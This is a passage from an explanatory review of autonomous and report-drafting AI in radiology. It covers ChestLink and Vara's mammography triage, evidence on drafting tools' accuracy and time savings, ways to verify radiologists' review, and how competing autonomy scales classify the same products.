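So little would have been lost because radiologists found few cancers among the women whose mammograms had the tag. They recalled 3,067 of these 262,055 women and found cancer in 45. Among the same number of women picked at random from the study, about 1,600 would have had a cancer that screening found. Radiologists recalled 68 women with the tag for each cancer they found, compared with about seven in the study as a whole.

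But 45 is a minimum, because Eisemann and colleagues had not yet followed the women long enough to count interval cancers. The tag may also have made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a safety-net alert. Among mammograms that the AI classed as normal, they found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the group where at least one reader used the software and 0.23 in the group where neither could see the tag. These rates are unadjusted and are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, so the difference could easily come from which mammograms radiologists chose to read with the software.

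The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms as they did in the study, and that Vara would use the same threshold. ATMON sets a threshold for each site, so the share of mammograms released could be higher or lower than 56.7%. Vara's announcement cites no study in which no radiologist read the released mammograms. In the Swedish MASAI trial, too, every examination was read by at least one radiologist.

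### Checking software that works alone

When a radiologist reads every scan, a hospital can compare her conclusions with the software's and notice if they start to disagree more often. The hospital can't make that comparison for scans the software reports on its own. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists read a random sample of those scans.

Auditing a sample of released scans should work well for chest X-rays if the error rate is close to the Danish one, because an audit of 100 released X-rays would find about eight abnormal ones. It would work badly for screening mammograms, where the known rate was one missed cancer in about 5,800. A typical PRAIM site screened roughly 2,000 women a month, and the AI would have released about 1,100 of their mammograms. If radiologists audited 5% of these, they would expect to find one missed cancer in more than eight years.

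Monitoring the cancer detection rate, as ATMON does, is also slow. A site of that size finds about 12 cancers a month. If the software began releasing one in ten of them by mistake, the monthly count would fall to about 11, a drop nobody could distinguish from chance. ATMON's other signals, such as a new machine or a sudden change in the scores, can give a much earlier warning, but they show only that something has changed. A programme would have to count interval cancers over several years to learn how many cancers the software has released.

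### Permission and use

Hospitals may not be legally allowed to use a product even if it has a CE mark. In the United Kingdom, the regulations on medical radiation require a human operator to be the final signatory of a report, so Nash and colleagues conclude that the law currently prohibits autonomous reporting. Hardian Health reads the EU's radiation directive in a similar way, because the directive makes a practitioner responsible for evaluating the image. Under data protection law, patients can also object to significant decisions made by software alone, so hospitals would need a way for them to opt out.

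Germany's binding national guideline for breast screening requires two radiologists to read each mammogram independently, and Vara already supplies more than half of the country's screening programme. The company acknowledges that some guidelines do not yet permit autonomous triage and that programmes will not adopt it "tomorrow". It believes ATMON provides the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. On the stricter reading in the Spanish guide for radiologists, the Act would not allow ATMON, because nobody oversees the individual result.

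There is little public evidence that anyone relies on reports that no radiologist has reviewed. Oxipit expected the first hospitals to start doing so in early 2023. In a later case study, it describes a clinic that uses "autonomous healthy CXR [chest X-ray] reporting", but this is the company's own account. At Vestre Viken, a Norwegian hospital trust, ChestLink writes preliminary reports for radiologists, and reporting without their review is a "future goal", according to Oxipit's announcement of the pilot. Sectra, a Swedish supplier of medical imaging software, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April (Sectra, 2026), which may help ChestLink spread faster.

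### The shortage of radiologists, and their objections

The main argument for the practice is that there are too few radiologists. Nash and colleagues report that the United Kingdom has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and that an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. If AI reported the normal X-rays in that queue, those patients would get an answer within minutes, and radiologists would have more time for the remaining scans.

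The share of reading time saved is smaller than the share of scans removed, because normal scans are the quickest to read. In PRAIM, radiologists using the software spent a mean of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. The tagged mammograms made up 59% of those read with the software, and removing them would have saved about 46% of the reading time. In the Danish hospitals, ChestLink would have removed less than a tenth of the chest X-rays, which would not make up for a 30% shortage of staff.

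Some objections concern the work left to radiologists. If the easy scans disappear, a radiologist spends the whole day on difficult ones, which is more tiring. She may also lose her sense of what normal looks like and start to see disease where there is none. Trainees need normal scans even more, because a large part of their training is learning to call an image normal with confidence. Nash and colleagues propose giving trainees collections of normal cases and mixing some normal scans back into radiologists' lists. Both measures would use up part of the time the AI saves.

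Another objection is that a correct report can still mislead. Suppose the former smoker's spot were hidden behind a rib, so that his X-ray looked normal. A radiologist who saw on the request that he had smoked for decades, coughed for a month and lost weight might still recommend a CT scan. Software that analyzes only the image would report no abnormality, and the family doctor might not investigate further.

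The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists (RANZCR) opposes removing the radiologist. Its *Autonomous AI Position Paper* (2024) advocates a "human in the loop", and in a summary the following month, RANZCR (2024) insisted that professionals stay involved in decisions "no matter how advanced the AI". The college warns that even a small error can have serious consequences and that people must be able to understand how the software reached its output. AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight* reports that the college's president, John Slavotinek, said AI could free up specialists' time and end backlogs, but asked members to supervise it closely. American radiology societies had raised similar concerns with the FDA in 2020.

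The college's position doesn't depend on an error rate, so better results from ChestLink or Vara would not satisfy it. That position is hard to defend on safety alone, given that the Danish radiologists' own reports missed 39 of 597 critical X-rays. Accountability is a stronger argument for it, because a radiologist who signs a report is responsible for it, while Nash and colleagues find no established framework for deciding who is responsible for an autonomous system's mistake. Patients seem to share the college's caution. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

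Plesner takes a position between the two. After a separate study in which radiologists generally outperformed AI at identifying lung diseases, he said AI was effective at identifying normal chest X-rays but "should not be autonomous for making diagnoses" (RSNA, *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray*).

### The United States

The FDA does not appear to have authorised anything comparable in radiology by December 2026. Its triage category would not cover ChestLink or Vara's new mode, because both remove scans from the reading queue.

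Recent FDA clearances keep the radiologist involved. In September 2026, DeepHealth received clearance for chest X-ray software built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes the software as computer-aided detection. Qure.ai, which makes the software that Kumar and colleagues tested in England, announced two more clearances on 30 November in *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026). One is for software that assists physicians by finding and characterising lung nodules on CT scans.

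## AI that drafts the radiology report

Unlike ChestLink and Vara's software, a drafting tool writes about abnormal scans as well as normal ones, but a radiologist edits and signs every report. The draft may already contain the findings, conclusion and recommendation.

### How an image becomes text

Most of these tools are vision-language models, which take in an image and produce text. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in Illinois, uses on its X-rays. If the former smoker were a patient there, the system would put his new X-ray beside the one from three years earlier in a single square image. An image encoder divides the square into 4,096 patches and converts them into numbers that represent what they show. A text decoder receives these numbers and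 a short prompt with the reason for the X-ray, the time since the earlier one and the radiologist's name. It then writes the report one word or part of a word at a time, basing each on the image, the prompt and the text so far. The whole process takes about three seconds.

The model learned from the hospital's own X-rays and reports, so it writes like a radiologist, whether or not what it writes is true of this patient. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* lists typical errors, such as leaving out a nodule, inventing a finding or placing a collapsed lung on the wrong side, and warns that fluent text can mask these errors.

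A detection program is much easier to test than one that drafts reports, because it gives one score for one condition and its developer can measure the sensitivity and specificity of that score. A draft may mention any of thousands of findings, each with a location, a severity and a comparison with the last scan. Louis Blankemeier, who runs Cognita, a company that makes report-drafting software, said that testing every possible finding would be infeasible (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*).

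The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of findings a draft covers. Suppose an AI checks for 50 possible findings and wrongly reports each one in 1% of the people who don't have it (a specificity of 99%). If the errors were independent, about 40% of healthy patients would get a draft with at least one false finding.

One way around this is to fix the list of findings in advance. a2z Radiology AI tested its CT software, a2z-Drafter, separately on each of 182 findings. The software outputs the findings it detects, and the hospital's reporting system can turn them into draft text. A fixed list makes the software easier to evaluate, but the software cannot mention a finding that is not on the list.

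### What the software starts from

Companies use the term "AI reporting" for several different tasks, and what the radiologist has to check in the text depends on the information the software was given.

| The software starts from | It writes | The radiologist can check the text against |
|---|---|---|
| The image | Findings, and often a conclusion | The image |
| Her notes or dictation | Full prose | Her notes and her memory of the image |
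| Her finished findings | The conclusion, or "impression" | The findings on the same page |

Dictation software that expands a radiologist's notes is already on sale. RADIN Health (2026) claims its version speeds up reporting by up to 70%. Wang and colleagues' CopilotCAD is a mixed case because it works from both the radiologist's words and measurements of the scan.

Summarising is the easiest job to check. In *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), ten clinicians rated impressions for 200 cancer CT reports without knowing who or what had written them. A model from Rad AI, a company that helped run the study, did about as well as radiologists on completeness and correctness. Its impressions averaged 34 words, compared with 41 for the radiologists and 75 for general-purpose models, according to TechTarget's *Why radiologists prefer domain-specific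 AI over generic AI*.

Software can make mistakes even when it only rearranges text. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), a language model sorted existing reports into templates, and trainee radiologists found content with no basis in the original in 1.0% of X-ray reports and 1.5% of CT reports. Among the 100 reports that matched their originals least well, the main error was incomplete copying in 63 and invented content in four. The trainees could find these omissions by comparing two texts, but a radiologist checking a draft written from an image has to examine the image to find what the draft left out.

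The FDA's January 2026 guidance makes a similar distinction, exempting some software that summarises a radiologist's findings but none that analyses the image.

### Time saved at Northwestern

Huang and colleagues' study is the main evidence from clinical use. Between November 2023 and April 2024, radiologists at Northwestern used AI-drafted reports for 11,980 X-rays. The researchers compared these with 11,980 X-rays that the same radiologists had read just before they first used the software.

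With AI drafts, the average time to document an X-ray fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, or 15.5%. Given the margin of error, the true saving could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists who didn't use the drafts got no faster over the same period, so a general speed-up is an unlikely explanation. But the study was not randomised, and radiologists chose when to use a draft, so they may have done so more often on X-rays that suited the tool. Carey's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* says reporting efficiency rose by nearly a quarter in a later Northwestern study of 52,230 CT scans.

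To measure accuracy separately, the researchers had other radiologists rate 800 of the final reports, half written before the software was introduced and half written with it, without knowing which were which. The raters found no difference in clinical accuracy, though they agreed only fairly well with one another.

The researchers also counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists attach to a report after signing it, and found 16 before the software and 17 with it. This is weak evidence, because a radiologist writes an addendum only if somebody notices the mistake. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* cites figures for busy Chinese hospitals that imply potentially harmful errors in up to about 1% of reports. Northwestern's addendum rate was about 0.13%. Its radiologists may well make fewer errors than those at the Chinese hospitals, but addenda could easily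 miss most of the errors they do make.

The timings also don't show how radiologists saved the 29 seconds. Dictating less doesn't harm the patient, but a radiologist who spends less time looking at the image may miss something. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists reported that AI assistance cut the time they needed to read a CT scan and write the report from 26 to 13 minutes. They also said that they had reviewed each scan carefully themselves and missed nothing. If so, most of the saving came from writing, but this relies on their own account, and the paper says accuracy and safety need separate evaluation.

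### How good the drafts are

On chest X-rays, the best AI drafts come close to radiologists' reports. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a study in which readers gave 8,580 ratings each to AI drafts and radiologists' reports. They accepted 70.5% of the drafts and 73.3% of the radiologists' reports, and judged that 18.5% of the drafts and 17.8% of the radiologists' reports had missed something. In another study in the review, at least half of the raters considered the AI's report as good as the clinician's or better in 78% of cases from one collection of X-rays and 56% from another. A single figure for draft quality is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which patients it came from.

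Local training can greatly improve a drafting model's sensitivity. SimonMed (2026), an American chain of imaging centres, retrained a model on more than 150,000 of its own examinations. Sensitivity for lung nodules rose from 62.6% to 80.8%, with a modest loss of specificity. Even after retraining, the drafts would leave out about one nodule in five.

A draft can also include a finding the radiologist would have missed. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* reports the largest test of this, on 237,905 examinations that radiologists had already read without AI. Panels of radiologists reviewed a sample of cases in which the draft or the original report had flagged one of 50 conditions. The panels did not know which source had flagged it. The drafts added about 40% more confirmed findings on average.

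Mosaic owns Cognita, whose models it was testing. The panels looked only at cases that the draft or the radiologist had flagged, so they could not count what both had missed. The figure also counts what the drafts add without subtracting what they leave out. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) reports a smaller internal result that suggests how far the errors overlap. The company's drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed, but they missed the other 37% too.

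Less experienced radiologists may benefit most from AI drafts. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists wrote better reports when they started from AI drafts, scoring 4.36 for quality versus 4.12 without them. But *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), the study's preprint, reports that most of the experts preferred the AI's unedited report to the radiologist's in only 30% of comparisons. A senior radiologist also corrected every report before the hospital released it, a safeguard that many hospitals would not have.

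### Errors that survive the radiologist

The accuracy of the signed report matters more to the patient than the accuracy of the draft. The most direct way to test the radiologist's review is to put known errors into drafts and see which ones remain in the signed reports.

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) tested AI-drafted reports in a small pilot, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*. They had GPT-4 write drafts for 20 chest CT scans and insert one to three errors into half of them. Three readers, one qualified radiologist and two in training, each reported some scans from these drafts and the others from a standard template. Median reporting time was 435 seconds with the drafts and 573 seconds with the template. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report with the drafts and 0.38 without them, a difference that could easily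 be due to chance.

This is encouraging but very thin evidence. Only about 15 of the readings involved a draft with planted errors. Even if the readers had corrected all 15, the true share of such drafts they would leave uncorrected could still have been almost one in five. The comparison also favored the drafts, because the standard template described every organ as normal, so a reader who overlooked something would sign a false statement with either the template or the draft. The software also highlighted abnormal findings in the drafts, which drew attention to invented findings but not to missing ones. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI.

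No larger trial of this kind has come to light, but *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a test of Aidoc's drafting tool, First Read, on more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray images. Clinicians made fewer major errors with the drafts. Some of the drafts' own errors could still have ended up in the final reports, as long as the drafts prevented more. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) covers AI that marks mammograms rather than drafting reports, and there the AI's errors clearly did affect radiologists' readings. When the AI missed a cancer, unaided radiologists had 32% higher sensitivity than those using it.

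*For the record* reviews software used outside radiology to draft notes from conversations with patients. It reports that clinicians' editing cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, and adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. Fluent prose might make the problem worse by sounding more certain than it should, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

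Radiologists can also make a draft worse. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), eight readers reported 35 bedside chest X-rays in different ways, including on a form prefilled by AI. The prefilled form made them more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate still, so their changes introduced more errors than they corrected. Six of the eight said they had little trust in the AI, according to EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting*.

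Hospitals could have another program check the text, but early results are poor. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* bases the finding in its title on a test with 1,024 altered reports. Newer models may do better, though a program that reads only the text still could not tell that the draft had left out the former smoker's nodule.

### What regulators have allowed

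As of early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have cleared any tool that drafts open-ended reports from images. It has given three such tools breakthrough designation, a status for devices that could better diagnose or treat serious conditions. Companies with this designation get more regular contact with the FDA, sometimes a more flexible trial design, and priority review, but they still cannot sell the product until the FDA authorises it.

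Cognita's chest X-ray model received the FDA's breakthrough device designation in March 2026, reportedly the first for generative AI in radiology (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*). Aidoc's First Read followed in June. First Read analyses chest X-rays broadly, but its designation covers only four life-threatening findings, according to a footnote in Aidoc (2026). Harrison.ai announced its own designation in late November, after the FDA rejected its petition to skip 510(k) review in April. The company notes that only 16% of breakthrough devices have reached authorisation, though many of the others must still be in development.

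American patients can already receive reports that began as AI drafts. Radiologists at Radiology Partners, a large practice, use Cognita's models under a research protocol, and some Aidoc customers use First Read in the same way.

The FDA has cleared narrower software that writes reports. An earlier Siemens product for chest CT measures the lungs, heart and aorta and puts the results in a structured report, according to Health Data Management's *FDA clears 3 modules of cloud-based platform for chest images*. DeepHealth's breast ultrasound software, which the FDA cleared in July, drafts a conclusion as well as measurements (DeepHealth, 2026). It finds a lesion, describes its shape, margin and other features in standard terms, and generates a report with "key findings and impressions". The physician keeps control of the final assessment. Because the software covers only one organ and one type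 of abnormality, the company could test it with ordinary methods.

In Europe, a2z-Drafter received a Class IIb certificate in November for CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis. The radiologist must review the whole scan independently and remains responsible for the diagnosis. The product is not cleared in the United States.

### Low on one scale, high on another

Suppose software drafts a complete report on the former smoker's X-ray. The radiologist looks at the image, changes nothing and signs.

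A scale based on sign-off places this software near the bottom because the radiologist must approve every report, can change any part of it, and is responsible for the result. For decades, trainees in teaching hospitals have drafted reports for senior radiologists to correct, and they are not considered to be practising independently. Huang and colleagues also compare the software to a trainee.

A radiologist's signature on someone else's draft does not guarantee a thorough review. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* reports that senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day, and that even experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle errors with clinical consequences.

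The same software ranks near the top of a scale based on the work done, because it found the spot, characterised it, compared it with the old X-ray, drew the conclusion and wrote the text. Wang and colleagues, for example, assign L4 to systems whose detailed suggestions an expert may refine. This ranking reflects a change in the radiologist's job, which Blankemeier describes as moving from dictating the report to checking and editing it. It also points to the software as the most likely source of error, since the software produced the content.

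But a scale that counts steps would rank a drafting tool above ChestLink, because ChestLink writes only normal reports and the drafting tool also describes tumours and fractures. It would do so even though a radiologist signs all the drafting tool's reports and nobody sees ChestLink's before they go out. Anyone using such a scale to decide which product needs closer supervision would wrongly choose the drafting tool.

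Bergui and Stecco's disclosure levels avoid some of this by recording both that software wrote the draft and that a radiologist validated it, but they include no check on the validation. The low placement is fair if the radiologist would have noticed a nodule missing from the draft, but if she signs whatever appears on the screen, the software is in effect reporting alone. Two radiologists in the same hospital could differ in how carefully they check the same tool's drafts, so the tool's autonomy cannot be determined from its design alone.

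### Evidence that a review was real

Edit rates are the easiest evidence to collect, because the reporting software can compare the draft with the signed report. They are hard to interpret because, as *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out, few edits may mean a good draft or a careless reader. Vendors tend to interpret few edits as a sign of a good draft. *KnowBench* (2026), a benchmark for drafted clinical notes outside radiology, counts it as a success that clinicians signed 97.99% of the drafted content without changing its substance.

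How often radiologists accept each other's reports gives a rough idea of how often they would accept AI drafts. Readers in the large chest X-ray study accepted only 73.3% of reports by other radiologists. If a department signed 98% of its chest X-ray drafts unchanged, its readers would have to agree with the software far more often than with human colleagues, or be less critical than the readers in the study. RSNA describes another study in which chest radiologists accepted 64% of more than 1,500 AI drafts without changes, a rate consistent with their having read the drafts.

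The number of words changed in a draft is a poor measure of how important the changes are. At Northwestern, the typical chest X-ray draft needed about 31 word changes per 100 words and other X-rays needed 63, yet radiologists saved time on both. Many of those changes may have been stylistic, whereas changing the single word "left" to "right" could prevent an operation on the wrong side. *RADAR* (2026) offers a better method, in which a radiologist sorts the differences between preliminary and final reports into corrections, additions and clarifications, and rates each as critical, moderate or negligible. A hospital that did this could track how often its radiologists add an important finding that the draft lacked.

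A very short reading time can show that a radiologist did not examine the scan, as when one signs a chest CT after ten seconds. Less extreme times are as ambiguous as editing. In *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with AI drafts, and their average time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds over seven batches. The share of drafts they found acceptable rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. They may have learned where the drafts were reliable, or they may have looked less carefully. Eye tracking could help distinguish these explanations by recording whether a reader looked at the part of the image containing the nodule, but few hospitals would install it outside a study.

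A hospital can test how well its radiologists review AI drafts by planting errors in them. Suppose it removes an important finding from each of 200 drafts over a year, and the radiologists put back 170, or 85%. If the software leaves out an important finding in 4% of drafts, and radiologists catch those omissions at the same rate, about 0.6% of signed reports will still lack one. Edit rates and reading times can't provide this estimate. The hospital would have to stop any report with a planted error from reaching the patient's doctor. The planted errors would also have to be as subtle as the software's real ones, since obvious errors would make the radiologists look better at reviewing than they are.

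The hospital could also have radiologists read the image before they see the draft, but that would lose some of the time saved. The order of work may matter in court as well. AJMC (2026) reports on a malpractice study suggesting that a "double-read" procedure with AI could reduce a radiologist's liability. The researchers don't know whether it would do so when the AI had missed the abnormality.

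## The same products placed on each scale

As with drafting tools, the rank of some other products depends on the scale. The table below places five products on five scales. ImageChecker marks suspicious areas on mammograms, ContaCT alerts specialists to suspected strokes, IDx-DR screens for diabetic eye disease, ChestLink reports normal chest X-rays, and Northwestern Medicine's tool drafts X-ray reports for radiologists to sign.

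An asterisk means people who wrote the scale put this kind of product at that level. The other placements are inferences from the published definitions. A question mark means another level would also be defensible. The billing column uses the definitions in force until the end of 2026.

| Product | Bitterman, Aerts and Mak (1–5) | Ghuwalewala and colleagues (0–5) | Ungureanu and colleagues (0–4) | Bergui and Stecco (0–5) | Billing scheme (CPT) |
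|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageChecker | 1 | 2? | 0.1* | No level fits | Assistive* |
| ContaCT | 1? | 2* | 1? | No level fits | Assistive? |
| IDx-DR | 4? | 3? | 4? | 5? | Autonomous*, Level I? |
| ChestLink | 3? | 3? | 2*? | 4* | Autonomous, level unclear? |
| Northwestern's drafting tool | 2? | 2 by approval, 5* by task? | 1? | 3* | Augmentative? |

### The doubtful placements

ImageChecker fits Level 2 of Ghuwalewala and colleagues' scale better than Level 1, where software never interprets the image. The fit is imperfect because they describe Level 2 as automated prioritisation, and ImageChecker doesn't reorder anything. Neither ImageChecker nor ContaCT writes any of the report, so neither fits any of Bergui and Stecco's levels.

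**ContaCT.** ContaCT's alert only informs the specialist, which suggests Level 1 on Bitterman, Aerts and Mak's scale, but the program sends it without anyone's approval, which could justify Level 2. On Ungureanu and colleagues' scale, ContaCT is an additional tool (Level 1). It also separates suspicious scans from the rest, as Level 2 software does, but under its label, nobody may rely on it for the scans it doesn't flag. The billing scheme's assistive class covers software that detects without analyzing. ContaCT displays only a suspicion, but it bases that on measurements of blood vessels, so one could call it augmentative.

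**IDx-DR.** On Bitterman, Aerts and Mak's scale, IDx-DR fits Level 4 because a family doctor's office has nobody on hand to interpret retinal photographs, unless a later referral counts as a backup. It fits neither Level 3 nor Level 4 on Ghuwalewala and colleagues' scale. Their Level 4 is for software that works on images from many sources, and IDx-DR is limited to one camera model. Their Level 3 requires a doctor who can override the software, and the office has no such doctor. IDx-DR partly matches Ungureanu and colleagues' Level 4 because nobody validates the result, but that level describes a final diagnosis and IDx-DR gives a screening result. Bergui and Stecco's Level 4 covers routine reports, but IDx-DR also issues positive results. That points to their Level 5, which they call "not yet realized", presumably because they had only radiology in mind.

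The AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* puts software at Level I, the lowest autonomous level, if a physician must act to implement its conclusion. IDx-DR is probably at Level I because the family doctor still has to refer the patient, though some would say its result already starts managing the patient.

**ChestLink.** Radiologists read every X-ray that ChestLink does not release, so they are the backup in Bitterman, Aerts and Mak's Level 3, but the X-rays it releases have no backup. On Ghuwalewala and colleagues' scale, Level 4 software may call a radiologist only for complex cases. ChestLink would have left more than nine in ten X-rays to radiologists in the Danish test, so Level 3 on that scale is a closer fit.

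Ungureanu and colleagues list the selection of normal images among the uses of Levels 1 and 2, but at their Level 2 a radiologist still writes up the normal cases, and with ChestLink nobody does. ChestLink fits Level 2 of the Spanish original much better. None of the billing levels suits it. Level I requires physician action, and a normal report from ChestLink can take effect without any. Level II requires a warning before release, and ChestLink gives none. A doctor who disagrees has to contest the report, as at Level III, but that level is for software that initiates management, and a normal report usually ends the investigation.

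**Northwestern's drafting tool** is assistive on Bitterman, Aerts and Mak's scale because the radiologist makes the decision. Its draft already contains a conclusion, which suggests Level 2 rather than Level 1. On Ghuwalewala and colleagues' scale, the tool combines a Level 5 task with Level 2 approval. At Ungureanu and colleagues' Level 1, the radiologist formulates the result, but here she edits one formulated by the software. The billing scheme's augmentative class fits because a physician interprets the image and reports on it. Autonomous Level I would fit almost as well, since the draft offers a diagnosis that has no effect until she signs.

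### Why the scales disagree

Most of the disagreement arises because the scales measure different things. Bitterman, Aerts and Mak look mainly at who responds to a finding and whether a backup is available. Ungureanu and colleagues grade by which results a radiologist validates, and Bergui and Stecco grade by who produced the text. According to the AMA, the billing classes depend on the work that software does on the physician's behalf. Ghuwalewala and colleagues use the task to define Levels 1, 2 and 5, but the operating conditions to define Levels 3 and 4.

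These differences can reverse the order of two products. ChestLink ranks above the drafting tool on every scale that gives weight to approval. On Ghuwalewala and colleagues' scale, it ranks lower when the products are judged by task, with ChestLink at Level 3 and the drafting tool at Level 5.

IDx-DR ranks above ChestLink on three of the scales and ties with it on the other two. Both issue results that no clinician has checked. On Bitterman, Aerts and Mak's scale, IDx-DR is one level higher because hospitals that use ChestLink employ radiologists, while family doctors' offices that use IDx-DR have no eye specialist. Ghuwalewala and colleagues' scale gives more weight to narrow operating conditions, which both products have, so they tie there. They also tie in the billing scheme, because its main classes do not depend on whether a specialist is available as backup.

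Converting a level from one scale to another is therefore unsafe, even where the numbers and names match. A hospital that knows only that ChestLink is at Level 3 on Ghuwalewala and colleagues' scale cannot work out its level on Bergui and Stecco's, because that level depends on who wrote the report, which the first scale doesn't record at Level 3.

### The clinician's role at each level

The scales are easier to compare by the clinician's role. A clinician acting as a reader examines every image and forms her own conclusion. An approver also sees every image but checks a conclusion or draft that the software produced. A backup examines only the cases the software passes to her, and an auditor examines a sample of finished reports. At the highest level of most scales, no clinician looks at individual cases.

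| Clinician's role | Bitterman, Aerts and Mak | Ghuwalewala and colleagues | Ungureanu and colleagues | Bergui and Stecco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0.1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Approver | 2 | 2 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| Backup on request | 3 | 3, 4 | 3 | None |
| Auditor of a sample | None | None | None | 4 |
| Absent from individual cases | 4, 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

These matches are approximate because some levels combine two roles. The table leaves out the billing scheme, whose three main classes specify only whether a physician interprets the data.

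"Level 4" has three meanings across the four scales. On one scale the radiologist waits for requests, on another the radiologist audits a sample, and on the other two the radiologist plays no part in individual cases. A hospital manager budgeting for a "Level 4" product could need several radiologists or none.

The same role can involve very different work. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) distinguishes a sequential workflow, in which the clinician reviews the case before seeing the AI's output, from a concurrent one, in which the clinician has the output from the start. ImageChecker's instructions prescribe the sequential order. A drafting tool is normally used concurrently, because its value lies in having the text ready when the radiologist opens the scan. Bergui and Stecco's scale comes closest to recording this order, by distinguishing Level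 2 from Level 3.

The order matters because a wrong suggestion can change the clinician's mind. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a mammography experiment in which trainees were right about 80% of the time when the AI was right, but only about 20% of the time when it misled them. When the AI wrongly downgraded a finding, readers at every level of experience were equally likely to be misled. An approver in this position provides much less protection than the scale implies, and a trainee may provide less than a consultant in the same role.

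### Three kinds of supervision

Many of these definitions rely on the word "supervision" or "oversight", which can mean checking every case, some cases, or only those someone asks to have checked. Suppose three hospitals each take 1,000 chest X-rays from patients like those in the Danish test.

- At a hospital with a drafting tool, radiologists check all 1,000 reports.
- At a hospital with ChestLink, they read about 915. If they audit one in 20 of the reports that ChestLink releases, they check about four more.
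- At a hospital with a hypothetical program at Ghuwalewala and colleagues' Level 4, they check only the X-rays on which the program asks for help. If it never asks, they check none.

All three hospitals could claim that radiologists supervise the AI. Ungureanu and colleagues use "oversight" almost as broadly. They write that radiologists' oversight is required at every level except Level 4, but at Level 3 the radiologist approves only the complex cases.

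*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, a systematic review, separates supervision from autonomy. A Level 5 robot must be able to plan and carry out a whole operation without the surgeon, but the surgeon may supervise at any level. By that logic, a hospital could have a radiologist check every result from a fully autonomous program without changing the program's level. The level therefore measures what the program can do, which would be useful to an engineer, but a patient would still need to know whether anyone had looked at his scan.

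Morales Santos and colleagues note that Spanish rules for doctors in training already distinguish personal, indirect and on-demand supervision. The EU's AI Act has no such gradation for radiology, and its drafting in Spanish added to the confusion. The European Commission's 2020 white paper used "supervisión humana", but the Spanish version of its 2021 proposal for the Act used "vigilancia humana", or human surveillance. Vara's ATMON monitor is easier to describe as surveillance than as supervision.

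Morales Santos and colleagues' checklist for hospitals is more useful than a one-word label. It says a hospital should establish, among other things, whether a protocol assigns tasks to the software and the radiologist, whether staff can interrupt the software, and whether an interruption stops the process or hands control to the radiologist. The answer about interruptions would show whether a fallback exists. Bergui and Stecco's levels and the main billing classes don't show this.

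### Dividing the work instead of sharing it

On most of the scales, software takes over more and more of one job. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argued in 2025 that AI and radiologists should instead have separate roles, and described three arrangements. AI can go first, for example by assembling the patient's history before the radiologist interprets the scan. The radiologist can go first, and the AI can then write the report from her interpretation. Or the department can assign each case to AI, a radiologist or both.

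No single scale can rank an AI that compiles the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan against one that writes the report afterward. If the first leaves out an old cancer, the radiologist may not know to look for its return. The second can misstate her conclusion but cannot influence how she reaches it. She signs the report in both cases, so a scale based on sign-off treats them as equal. A scale based on the work the AI does would need a rule for whether compiling a history counts for more than writing a report, and none of the five has one.

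Case allocation is harder still to rank because the software's role changes between patients. ChestLink would handle about 9% of the Danish X-rays entirely on its own and do nothing for the rest, while a drafting tool does part of the work on all of them. ChestLink has more independence on each case it keeps, but the drafting tool affects many more patients, and a single score that averaged independence and number of patients would hide this difference.

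*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes two ways of using AI in mammography that present the same difficulty. In a simulation based on more than 280,000 examinations, AI served as the second reader whenever it agreed with the first radiologist, and another radiologist read the mammogram only when they disagreed. This removed up to 87% of second human readings. In a study in ordinary screening practice, two radiologists read every mammogram as usual. If they both cleared a woman but the AI flagged her, an arbitrator reviewed her mammogram. This found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women.

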